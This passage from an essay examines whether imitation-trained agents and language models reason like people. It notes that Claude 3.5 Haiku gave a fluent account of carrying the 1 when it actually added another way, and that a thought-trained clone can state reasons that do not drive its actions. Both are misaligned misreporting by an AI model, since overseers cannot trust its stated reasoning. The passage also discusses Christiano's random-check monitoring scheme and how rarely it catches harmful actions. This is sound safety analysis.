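These methods cover only a small part of what a network does. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Anthropic says that understanding the traced steps for a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours of human work. VPT makes between 3,600 and 12,000 decisions to get a diamond pickaxe, so nobody could examine a whole game this way. Failing to find a human-like step, or an alien one, is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it.

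Researchers have much less detailed evidence about the human side of the comparison. They can't rerun a player's decision with one signal in the brain changed and everything else the same. They have choices, response times, eye movements, brain scans and the player's own account. The brain-imaging result for Centaur has the same limit as a successful probe. It shows that the model's internal numbers contain information related to brain activity, but not that the model and the brain use that information in the same way. Eye movements show where people look, but not what they do with what they see. Researchers can change the input precisely, so the most direct comparison is to give people and the agent the same altered scene. For example, they can test whether players try to chop down a villager without scanning anyone's brain.

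The result of any comparison also depends on how closely one looks. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from 0 to 90 by its remainders on division by 7 and by 13. For example, a remainder of 3 on division by 7 allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, a remainder of 10 on division by 13 allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 fits both. In the networks, each neuron in the first layer responds to a group of possible answers that are close together on one of the circles, and several circles combined single out the correct answer. They found this structure in networks of both types and in simpler ones, with one to four layers.

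McCracken and colleagues don't dispute that the circuits differ in detail. Zhong and colleagues can be right that one network multiplies and the other averages, while McCracken and colleagues are right that both narrow down the answer in the same way. Whether a model and a person use the same method also depends on how much detail is compared. Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't carry the 1, so its method differs from that of a child doing a sum on paper. But some people add 36 and 59 in their heads by judging that the answer is a little over 90 and then working out that it ends in 5. Described that way, the model's method is much like theirs, although it works out both parts at once and a person may do one after the other.

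## When a different process matters, and attempts to train the process

Anyone who only wants the sum of 36 and 59 can accept Claude's way of adding, and a chess player who wants a human-like opponent can accept Maia or Allie. The programs' games will be much like those in the training data, and it does no harm if a program blunders for a reason no beginner has.

Other uses depend on inferring an agent's reasons from its actions. A psychologist who uses Centaur in place of participants wants to know what people would do in an experiment nobody has run, and Centaur's past successes help only if it responds to new conditions much as people do. The inference matters most in the safety argument that an agent that copies well-behaved people will also behave well.

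### From good examples to good conduct

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) write in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that an agent "imitating aligned human behavior sufficiently well should be aligned as well", where "aligned" means acting as the user intends. In *Against mimicry*, a post on the explanatory website Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and then does it. He thinks the idea is more sensible than it first appears, but ultimately seriously flawed.

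The argument needs four things to be true:

- the people in the recordings behaved well;
- the agent does what they would do in situations like the recorded ones;
- the agent also does what they would do in the situations where someone uses it;
- people would behave well in those situations too.

If people use the agent only in situations like the recorded ones, its process hardly matters. Suppose that the agent has the same information as the people it copies, and that the world responds to its actions as it does to theirs. Write $x_t$ for everything seen and done up to decision $t$, and $h$ and $\pi$ for the human and the agent's policies. The probability of a whole episode is a product of factors for the actions and factors for the world's responses. The factors for the world are the same in both cases and cancel, so over $T$ decisions

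$$\mathrm{KL}(P_h \,\|\, P_\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{P_h}\!\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(h(\cdot \mid x_t) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x_t)\big)\right] = T\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average divergence per decision. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, then limits how far the chance of any event $E$, such as an accident, can differ between the two:

$$|P_\pi(E) - P_h(E)| \le \sqrt{T\varepsilon/2}.$$

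This bound doesn't depend on how the agent computes its actions, so Block's lookup table would satisfy it as well as a person would. But the imitation must be extremely good for the bound to guarantee a small difference. Over 10,000 decisions, about eight minutes of Minecraft at VPT's pace, guaranteeing a difference of at most one percentage point requires an $\varepsilon$ of 0.00000002. Nobody could confirm such a figure, because the game's scenes hardly ever repeat and so nobody knows how unpredictable the players are.

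Small gaps in the score can hide serious faults. Imagine an agent that copies people perfectly except that, once in a thousand decisions, it does something harmful that no person would do. Its average log-likelihood is only 0.001 lower than a perfect copy's. Over 10,000 decisions, the chance that it does the harmful thing at least once is

$$1 - 0.999^{10{,}000} > 99.99\%.$$

The bound also fails if the person knew something the agent doesn't. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano treats this as a minor problem, because the predictor can predict the user's behaviour from the information it has. But the clone at the fork in the corridor does that and still misses the crate half the time. So even when the agent stays in familiar situations, the safety argument needs some process resemblance, in that the agent must have the same relevant information as the person.

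Resemblance in familiar situations is not enough to predict how an imitation agent will behave in unfamiliar ones. For example, the shadow clone's good record against enemies is weak evidence of what it will do where there are no shadows. A commenter in the online discussion *just imitate humans* also worries that people, and therefore imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. Process resemblance would not help with this, because a faithful copy would fail in the same way as the person.

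Using an imitation can itself create an unusual situation. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), an early writer on the dangers of AI, discussed a system that acts on predictions of what its human operator would say. Someone had claimed that it could fail catastrophically only if a prediction was wrong or the same system with the real operator would also have failed. Yudkowsky accepted this as long as nothing went wrong, but pointed out that people's behaviour could change. Suppose the system predicts the operator's answers to 99 questions and asks the real operator the hundredth. The operator hasn't seen the other 99 and may answer differently from someone who has.

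Christiano's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, on Arbital, proposes a way to train an imitator and check it while it is in use. Hugh, a person, and Arthur, an AI system, both do a task, and a second AI system, Eva, tries to tell whose work is whose. Arthur learns to pass for Hugh. Hugh has to complete the task but otherwise tries to pass for Arthur, so he looks for a method that Arthur can copy. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, they have no method in common, and the training fails even though both can move. Once Arthur is in use, the system randomly pauses a few of Arthur's decisions before they take effect, asks Hugh what he would do, and has Eva compare the two decisions.

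Christiano thinks a carefully engineered catastrophe is much less likely here because Arthur is trained only to be hard to tell from Hugh, not to bring about any result in the world. This reason doesn't require Arthur to think like Hugh, and Eva sees only what the two of them produce. The random checks also take their cases from actual use, which recordings can't do. The checks could still miss rare faults. If the system checks one decision in a hundred, 10,000 decisions give 100 checks, and if the agent does harm once in a thousand decisions, there is only about a 10% chance that those checks include a harmful one. Christiano would also check whenever another program suspects a mistake, which helps if that program can recognise the harm.

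Leike and colleagues give four caveats about imitation, most of which concern its usefulness more than its safety. Experts have to supply the demonstrations, which may be expensive. Even a perfect imitator can outperform the people it copies only in speed and consistency. The agent has to keep up the quality of its behaviour in new situations. Some of the thinking behind difficult tasks barely shows in people's actions, as when a person solves a problem by noticing an analogy with a different field. Leike and colleagues expect other methods to overtake imitation in the longer term, but think imitation agents might serve as research assistants until then.

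### Predicting people and being a person

The safety argument treats a good imitator as something like the people it imitates. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) disputes this for GPTs, language models trained to predict the next word of text that many different people wrote. He argues that predicting their text is different from being one of them, and harder.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. Someone can write "8051, 83, 97" by choosing 83 and 97 and multiplying them, but a program that predicts the line from left to right gets 8051 first and has to factor it. Similarly, people make mistakes without trying, but predicting which ones a person will make requires knowing that person well. An actress who correctly guesses your mistakes and plays them on stage need not be as error-prone as you.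 Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if training on such a task produced a system that thinks as people do.

The actress resembles Maia-2, which predicts a weak player's blunder although its internal numbers contain the information needed for the best move. The post's main critics accepted that training on human text doesn't limit a model to human ability, but they objected to the inference that the model's thinking will therefore be unlike a person's.

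In the discussion under the post, Christiano pointed out that you can learn little about a system that does a task imperfectly from how hard the task is to do perfectly. In a game of rock paper scissors where you see your opponent's move in advance, but in a strong code, perfect play requires breaking the code, which is in some sense harder than proving a famous theorem. But a program can win a third of its games by guessing.

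Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, replied that human brains also learn partly by predicting what their senses will receive, and that this task has no upper limit either. He thinks the differences lie in the data, the system's design and the limits on its resources. A system with limited resources might predict a person's systematic errors most efficiently by going through the process that causes them, and no realistic system could predict the random ones. So prediction can lead either to human-like thinking or to something very different. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that people predict the next sensory input at the same level at which an AI predicts the next word.

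Kulveit's point seems right to the extent that one of the two claims can be true without the other. A reviewer on another copy of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* added that, if the question is whether a model thinks differently from people, the difference in its training task should matter, not the task's difficulty. The difficulty of chess, for example, isn't enough to infer how a network plays it. Researchers had to examine Leela's network to find out that it looks ahead.

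Christiano also suggested asking a model directly how a news story will turn out, then asking it to write what a person would think, step by step, about the same question, and comparing the answers. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps of human thinking, which lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons as in people. He expects each method to be better in some ways. A very powerful predictor would gain almost nothing from copying the steps, but he thinks AI will transform society well before predictors are that powerful.

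One commenter argued that a model trained only on human chess games would learn to play like people and would lose badly to Stockfish. Another replied that if the records named the winner before the moves, a good enough predictor could be asked for a game that White wins and would then play better than any human. This might work, but asking for a winner's moves isn't the same as asking for the best moves. In the card game from Douglas and colleagues, a model asked to play like a winner usually opens with a heart, although diamonds are the sure way to win.

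The safety worry behind these disputes is that a system with abilities beyond those of the people it predicts might use them for something other than prediction. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. They rebut six arguments to the contrary, including one from Yudkowsky's post, and most of the six involve a subroutine inside the imitator. Their conclusion does not imply that imitators would behave well, since an agent that poses no threat to humanity's survival can still cause accidents.

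All of this concerns systems trained only to imitate, which few of the strongest systems now are. The same reviewer wrote that the question had become academic by 2024, because developers also train language models on artificial data and on rewards based on people's ratings. VPT and AlphaStar likewise started as clones and then learned from reward. Once an agent has learned from reward, it cannot be expected to behave well just because the people it copied did, unless something keeps its behaviour close to theirs, such as AlphaStar's penalty for departing from the clone.

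### Cloning thoughts along with actions

If actions reveal too little about reasons, engineers can try recording the reasons too. Leike and colleagues discuss a proposal to train a model on an expert's reasoning, including steps the expert wouldn't normally write down. For example, to estimate the number of pineapples in Denmark, the expert might ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each person eats in a year, and how long a pineapple stays in storage. With six million people, one pineapple each a year and two weeks of storage, the answer is about 230,000. A model that learned to ask and answer such questions could run faster than the expert or in many copies. If the expert's reasoning is aligned with the user, there is some hope that the model's will be too.

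Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, tried a version of this with an agent in a simple simulated world of rooms, keys and doors. One part of their network wrote a thought in words, and another chose an action based on the thought and the scene. The agent learned much faster than one trained only to copy actions, and its lead grew on tasks less like the training data. The researchers could also stop the agent when it wrote that it would take a forbidden action. But a planning program had produced both the demonstrations and the thoughts, so the experiment didn't test the method on human thoughts.

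Later work has combined human choices with artificial explanations of them. E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, used 4.7 million choices from a task in which people see three objects and pick the odd one out. Earlier researchers had fitted a list of 66 numbers to each object, for qualities such as how metallic it is. If $w_i$ is the list for object $i$, the model gives the probability that people see $i$ and $j$ as the most similar pair as

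$$p(i,j) = \frac{e^{w_i \cdot w_j}}{e^{w_i \cdot w_j} + e^{w_i \cdot w_k} + e^{w_j \cdot w_k}}.$$

E and colleagues guessed the reason for a choice by deleting each quality in turn and picking the one whose removal most changed the model's probability for the chosen pair. In an invented example with two qualities, a hammer scores 1.5 for metal and 0 for food, a spoon 1.5 and 1, and a banana 0 and 1. The model assigns a 72% probability to pairing the hammer with the spoon. This falls to 21% without the metal scores and rises to 83% without the food scores, so metal counts as the reason for leaving out the banana. A language model then writes a short explanation based on that quality. The explanation would be about metal even if the person had paired the hammer and spoon because both have handles.

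E and colleagues took three sizes of a model that accepts pictures and trained them on such explanations followed by the choices. On 453,642 new sets of objects, the trained models picked the same object as people 56% to 57% of the time, which was more often than before training and above the 33% expected from guessing. After training, the largest model's score rose from 53.2% to 57.6% on one general test with pictures and fell from 87.4% to 83.9% on another.

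They also report that the models' internal numbers became more similar to patterns of human brain activity. Before mapping these changes across the brain, they set all the decreases to almost zero because they considered them tiny and caused by noise. The map can therefore show only increases.

*HumanLLM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) went further and used language models to write all the thoughts. The team summarised about 12,000 papers into 244 psychological patterns, such as the spotlight effect, in which people overestimate how much others notice them. Language models then wrote 11,359 scenes in which several patterns interact, including the characters' inner thoughts, actions and speech. The team trained two models on these scenes and used another language model to score the results against checklists, on a scale from −100% to 100%.

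| Model | Single patterns | Interacting patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 18.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 25.7% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, before training | 26.0% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, after training | 32.8% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, without this training | 41.3% | 85.1% |

The training clearly helped, but Wang and colleagues claim that authentic human-likeness requires modelling the psychological processes behind behaviour. Gemini 3 Pro got the highest scores without their training, which counts against this claim, though it may have had an advantage because an earlier version of it wrote about half of the scenarios. No person's thoughts appear in the new scenes, so a high score means that a model writes the kind of thoughts one would expect based on a checklist drawn from psychology papers.

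### A thought is one more output

Training on thoughts doesn't remove the gap between behaviour and process. If $r$ is the recorded thought and $a$ the action, the network learns to increase

$$\log \pi(r, a \mid o) = \log \pi(r \mid o) + \log \pi(a \mid o, r).$$

The first term rewards the network for writing what the person wrote, and the second for doing what the person did. Since the second term still includes the observation $o$, the network can choose the action from the observation and ignore the thought. If the observation alone determines the person's action, ignoring the thought doesn't reduce the reward. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly gave a fluent account of carrying the 1, although it had added the numbers in another way.

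Suppose the player in the shooting game says "I hear footsteps" before turning round, and engineers train the shadow clone on these remarks. Shadow and footsteps nearly always occur together, so the clone can learn to write "I hear footsteps" whenever it sees a shadow. It then gives the player's reason for turning, although it is still reacting to the shadow. A person reading its remarks would trust it more without having better grounds to do so.

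Training a clone on the player's thoughts can't supply missing information either. At the fork, the player might think "she told me to go left". A clone without sound would learn to write this half the time and "she told me to go right" the other half, and then go whichever way it wrote. Its thoughts would refer to instructions it never heard, and it would find the crate no more often than before.

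Researchers can test whether the action depends on the thought by changing the thought and keeping everything else the same. If they replace "I hear footsteps" with "all quiet" and the clone stops turning round, the thought affects the action. They also have to test where the thought comes from, by playing footsteps without a shadow and checking whether the thought still appears. An agent that passes both tests uses the sound to form the thought and the thought to choose the action, at least in the cases tested.

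Even so, recorded thoughts can improve training. The driver in the dashboard example starts braking only 60 times an hour, but might think about pedestrians in thousands of frames, including many in which nothing happens. Each of those frames can train the network to detect pedestrians, which braking alone does only rarely. This may be part of why Hu and Clune's agent learned faster. The benefit still depends on the thoughts being accurate, and people are often wrong about why they did something.

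### Whether to want agents that reason like people

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers need methods for building "cognitively aligned" AI, which reasons as its user would if they had enough time and information, and explains that reasoning truthfully. They have in mind an agent that acts for someone, such as one that decides on a doctor's behalf who gets a kidney.

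A survey described three equally accurate AI systems to 150 people in the United States: one that can't explain its decisions, one that truthfully explains a way of reasoning foreign to people, and one that truthfully explains reasoning like that of a thoughtful, informed person. A significant majority preferred human-like reasoning in five of 16 areas, including moral dilemmas, bail and military targeting, while many had no preference about weather forecasts or scheduling meetings. For self-driving cars and kidney allocation, over 25% called it essential that the AI decide as they would, and about another 25% called it very desirable.

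The survey measures reactions to descriptions, and the description of human-like reasoning is the most flattering of the three. It also assumes truthful explanations, which Keswani and colleagues say current methods can't guarantee. When participants ranked more detailed versions, a foreign way of reasoning that was easy to understand and change came third, behind two human-like ones. So people partly want to be able to understand and correct a system, which might be possible even if it doesn't reason as they do.

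Keswani and colleagues also give an example of a model that is easy to inspect but wrong about how people decide. Programs that learn preferences from choices often assume that people add up weighted factors, but in interviews many people described thresholds instead, such as a limit beyond which one factor decides the matter.

They answer the objection that neural networks already work like brains by arguing that even the best networks reason at a different level of abstraction from people. Research on image classifiers gives this some support, since the overlap between people's mistakes and those of CORnet-S, the network modelled on primate vision, was barely above chance. They also respond to the claim that trust should depend on performance alone. They agree that accuracy is one of the most important criteria, but argue that in some important settings people want an AI that thinks like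 them or would benefit from one. The survey was about hypothetical systems, so it is only weak evidence of what people would want from real ones.

Critics also say that human-like reasoning would make systems less accurate. Keswani and colleagues see no reason in principle why it would, and cite early work in which accuracy did not always fall. That is plausible where people reason well, but a system that copies poor reasoning, such as that of drivers who misjudge distances in fog, will inherit the error. Modelling how the user would reason with enough time and information avoids this, but nobody has recordings of that reasoning. To deal with the amount of data needed to model one person, Keswani and colleagues suggest starting with narrow tasks and asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. The two may conflict, as with a manager who claims to value varied educational backgrounds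 but keeps hiring from elite universities. They would then show the user the conflict and ask whether to follow the reasons or the choices.

An agent that gives a second opinion may be more useful if it reasons differently from the person it advises. Suppose a doctor and a program each miss 10% of tumours. Both will miss the same tumour 1% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time if the program reasons exactly as the doctor does and makes the same mistakes. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that a different approach can catch errors that people miss, and don't claim that human-like reasoning is always best.

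Some differences between a person and their delegate may matter more than others. Keswani and colleagues cite a study of military medics, who were willing to hand decisions about treating the wounded to colleagues whose tolerance for personal risk differed from their own, within professional limits. But medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions were often unwilling to hand those decisions to a colleague who would treat members of their own group first.
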